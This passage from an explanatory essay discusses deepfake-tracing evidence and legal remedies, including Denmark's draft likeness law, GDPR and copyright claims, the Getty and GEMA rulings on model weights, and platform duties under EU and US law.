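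Denmark's deepfake law has taken longer than its publicity suggests. The draft had a start date of 31 March 2026, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, later gave the start date as July 2026. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported in October that the government was only then introducing the bill, which makes exceptions for satire, parody and political or social criticism. According to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year.

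The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025) reported that offenders under Denmark's bill would not face fines or prison, though they might have to pay compensation. In practice, the bill may mainly affect platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone who reports illegal content must explain precisely why it is illegal, and EPRS describes the Danish draft as a legal basis for such reports.

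Making any of these laws depend on a particular photo would also create a loophole. With some image models, a user can get a convincing picture of a famous actress just by typing her name. The harm to her is the same, but there is no identity photo to find.

### When the exact photo matters

Sometimes the photo does matter, although the investigator may not need to identify the exact file.

A defendant may say that the picture shows a lookalike or a person the software invented. Face recognition can't fully rebut this, since a good lookalike may also match. A trace can, because it shows which photos went into the tool. Clara's expert only has to show that the tool used some photo of her, even if the expert can't tell which of two frames in a burst it was. The same evidence would help prove that the maker meant to depict her, since a maker who chose her photo would find that difficult to deny.

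Suppose Clara sent a private photo to six friends, and investigators are certain that the AI tool used it. They think there is a 20 percent chance that it had reached someone else through a forwarded message or a hacked phone. If the six friends are otherwise equally likely suspects, each has about a 13 percent chance of having made the picture. The list of suspects is far shorter than it would be for a public portrait, but 13 percent is much too low to accuse anyone.

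Clara could narrow the search further by sending each friend a different photo. If the trace led to the one that only Maya received, investigators would know where to start. The photos would need to differ clearly, such as by being from different years, because hidden marks in an identity photo rarely survive a face swap. The trace still wouldn't prove that Maya made the picture, since she may have lost her phone, or someone may have used her photo to implicate her.

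The photo can also matter under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexualised deepfake of an identifiable politician is already unlawful processing of her personal data. If so, she could complain about the picture without tracing it back to the photos used.

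A person who agreed to be depicted can still have a complaint about training. Suppose a fashion model signs a contract that lets a company train a LoRA on 40 studio photos, and later suspects that it also used holiday photos from her private account. Both sides agree that she permitted the LoRA to depict her, so they dispute only which photos were in the fine-tuning set. She can ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her and for any available information about where it came from. She doesn't need a membership test if the company answers honestly, but if it denies having the holiday photos, a test could give a regulator a reason to inspect its files.

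The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a man who trains a LoRA at home and shows nobody the results. He would generally lose that exemption if he posted the pictures publicly.

Copyright claims depend most directly on the exact photo, and they often belong to someone other than the victim, usually the photographer or sometimes the photographer's employer. Clara would normally own the copyright in a selfie but perhaps not in her staff portrait. A US copyright takedown notice must identify the copyrighted work, whereas a request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't have to.

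Even if tracing perfectly identifies the photos used, a photographer may still lose a copyright case over the finished picture. Copyright in a portrait protects the photographer's choices, such as the lighting, framing and pose, but not the sitter's face. In a swap made with InSwapper, almost everything except the face comes from the base photo, so its photographer has a much stronger claim to the finished picture than the identity photo's photographer. The identity photo's photographer could have a better case if a generator like AnyPhoto copied the photo's lighting and expression. Downloading and uploading the photo also make copies, which may infringe copyright whatever the finished picture looks like, unless an exception applies.

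Denmark's planned law would instead give a right to the person in the picture. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) explains that the law treats a person's voice and appearance as a type of intellectual property related to copyright. European countries have traditionally protected them through personality rights, which people can't transfer to someone else. The law would let Clara object to an imitation regardless of who took the photo. But it might also let people sign the right away, for example in an employment contract.

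### Does a LoRA contain copies of its training photos?

A photographer who finds that someone trained a LoRA on her photos may want to stop a website from distributing the file. She has a much stronger case if the law treats the LoRA itself as a copy of the photos. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether an AI model counts as a copy of the works it was trained on.

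In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the developer of Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's photos. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this question.

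A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost exactly. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the model. The judgment was open to appeal.

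The two cases are easier to reconcile than they first appear because both the law and the evidence differed. The English court was interpreting the phrase "infringing copy" in UK legislation, while the Munich court applied the broader right of reproduction under German and EU law. GEMA could point to particular works that the model had reproduced, whereas Getty's case about the weights did not rest on showing that particular photos were stored in them.

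The method of tracing therefore matters for a LoRA. A membership test may show that someone trained the LoRA on a photo, which is good evidence that they copied it during training, but it doesn't show that the weights still hold a copy. Data extraction is much closer to the evidence in Munich. If a simple prompt makes the LoRA redraw a training photo in detail, the photographer can argue that the weights still contain the photo. A LoRA overfitted on 15 photos may be more likely to do this than a model trained on billions, though a court would probably want to see it happen with the photo in dispute.

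The photographer may not need this argument. If the defendant trained the LoRA on a computer in London, the photographer can sue in England over the copies he made during training, a claim that Getty had to abandon. The question about weights matters most when the training took place abroad or when the defendant only shares a file that someone else trained.

### Arguments against relying on tracing

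A wrong match could lead to a false accusation, but a correct match can mislead people too. If a fake traces back to a photo that Clara gave only to her former boyfriend, her friends and the police may assume that he made it. Someone else with access to his laptop could have chosen that photo so that he would be blamed. A photographer can also come under suspicion if the face came from a picture stolen from her archive.

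Making tracing available to everyone would require an enormous set of candidate photos. Since victims rarely have every photo of themselves, a tracing service might collect faces from across the internet. People could then use the resulting face-search database to stalk strangers or identify protesters. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, which had built such a database, €30.5 million. A service that searched only photos the victim supplied would avoid this problem but would miss photos taken by other people.

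Tracing could also put more of the burden on victims. A woman who asks a US platform to remove a fake intimate picture doesn't now have to supply any photo. If platforms came to expect a tracing report, she would have to collect her photos, hand them to an examiner and perhaps pay for the work, while the picture continued to spread. An inconclusive report might then give the platform an excuse to leave the picture up. This would be particularly unfair because an inconclusive report is the most likely result for most fakes.

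The maker may also be beyond the reach of the courts. Shultz and colleagues point out that many operators of deepfake sites are anonymous or based outside the EU. The GDPR requires certain foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but the authorities can rarely enforce this. Knowing which portrait was used doesn't help much if no court can reach the person who used it.

Tracing can still help a criminal investigation by corroborating other evidence against a suspect and revealing more victims. A fine-tuning set on a suspect's computer may contain photos of people who don't know that the suspect made pictures of them. If ten accounts post fakes that all trace back to the same private photo, the police have a reason to treat them as one case. These benefits come mostly after investigators have seized a computer or obtained a company's records.

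### Duties that need no trace

An alternative is to put duties on the services that make, host and promote these pictures. A site can remove a picture without knowing who made it, and an app developer can block a type of picture before anyone uploads a photo.

Euronews (2026) reported that people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times and that a single social media photo is enough to make a convincing image. The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, but investigating even a small share of these users one by one would be impossible, whereas banning the apps would affect all of their users at once.

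EU penalties are now high enough to matter to large companies. Breaking the nudification ban can cost a company €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The day the ban took effect, a grace period also ended for generative AI systems already on the market, so their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. These marks could make it easier to identify the tool behind a picture, but providers must add them whether or not anyone tries to trace it.

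Authorities have so far been able to act without tracing a photo. In November 2025 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, fined the company behind a nudification site £50,000 for failing to check its users' ages. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes how authorities almost immediately opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR after users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, flooded X with sexualised deepfakes around the start of 2026. Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports a first US conviction in April 2026, of someone in Ohio who had used AI to create and distribute intimate images.

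These cases don't show that the amount of abuse has fallen, and there is some evidence that takedowns alone leave much of it in place. In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This count includes search results for pages that may no longer exist or may never have held such a picture. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

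Shultz and colleagues found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which link to a nudification app beside the politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait. Tracing a fake to the portrait on such a page reveals almost nothing, because every visitor gets the same portrait. The page is much better evidence of who helped the maker.

Shultz and colleagues also found that Google still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site, for ten members almost four months after the authorities seized it in June 2026. They want search engines to remove every result for a domain once the authorities seize it. They also propose checks by app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, along with liability for companies that fail to prevent the abuse. A payment company can stop processing subscriptions for a nudification app without knowing whose photo someone uploaded.

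Duties of this kind can also cause harm. Miers calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The 48-hour deadline gives a platform little time to check a request, and the Act protects it from liability for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. A cautious platform will therefore remove almost anything reported, perhaps including journalism or pictures that the people shown agreed to publish. Photo tracing wouldn't solve this, because it can't show whether the person pictured consented. A quick appeal process for whoever posted the picture would be more useful.

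EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the EU ban through the wrong process and that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. A developer could stop serving European customers but keep selling an app elsewhere, including to people who use it on photos of Europeans.

Models that people run on their own computers are harder still to regulate, because users can remove the safeguards. The EU regulation therefore expects only corrective measures that are reasonable for how the developer released the system, including as open source. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of these models too. If a man makes a picture on his own computer and posts it, the site can remove it without identifying him. If he sends it privately to Clara's colleagues, there may be no site to ask for its removal,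 and finding him will depend mainly on the messages and the files on his computer.
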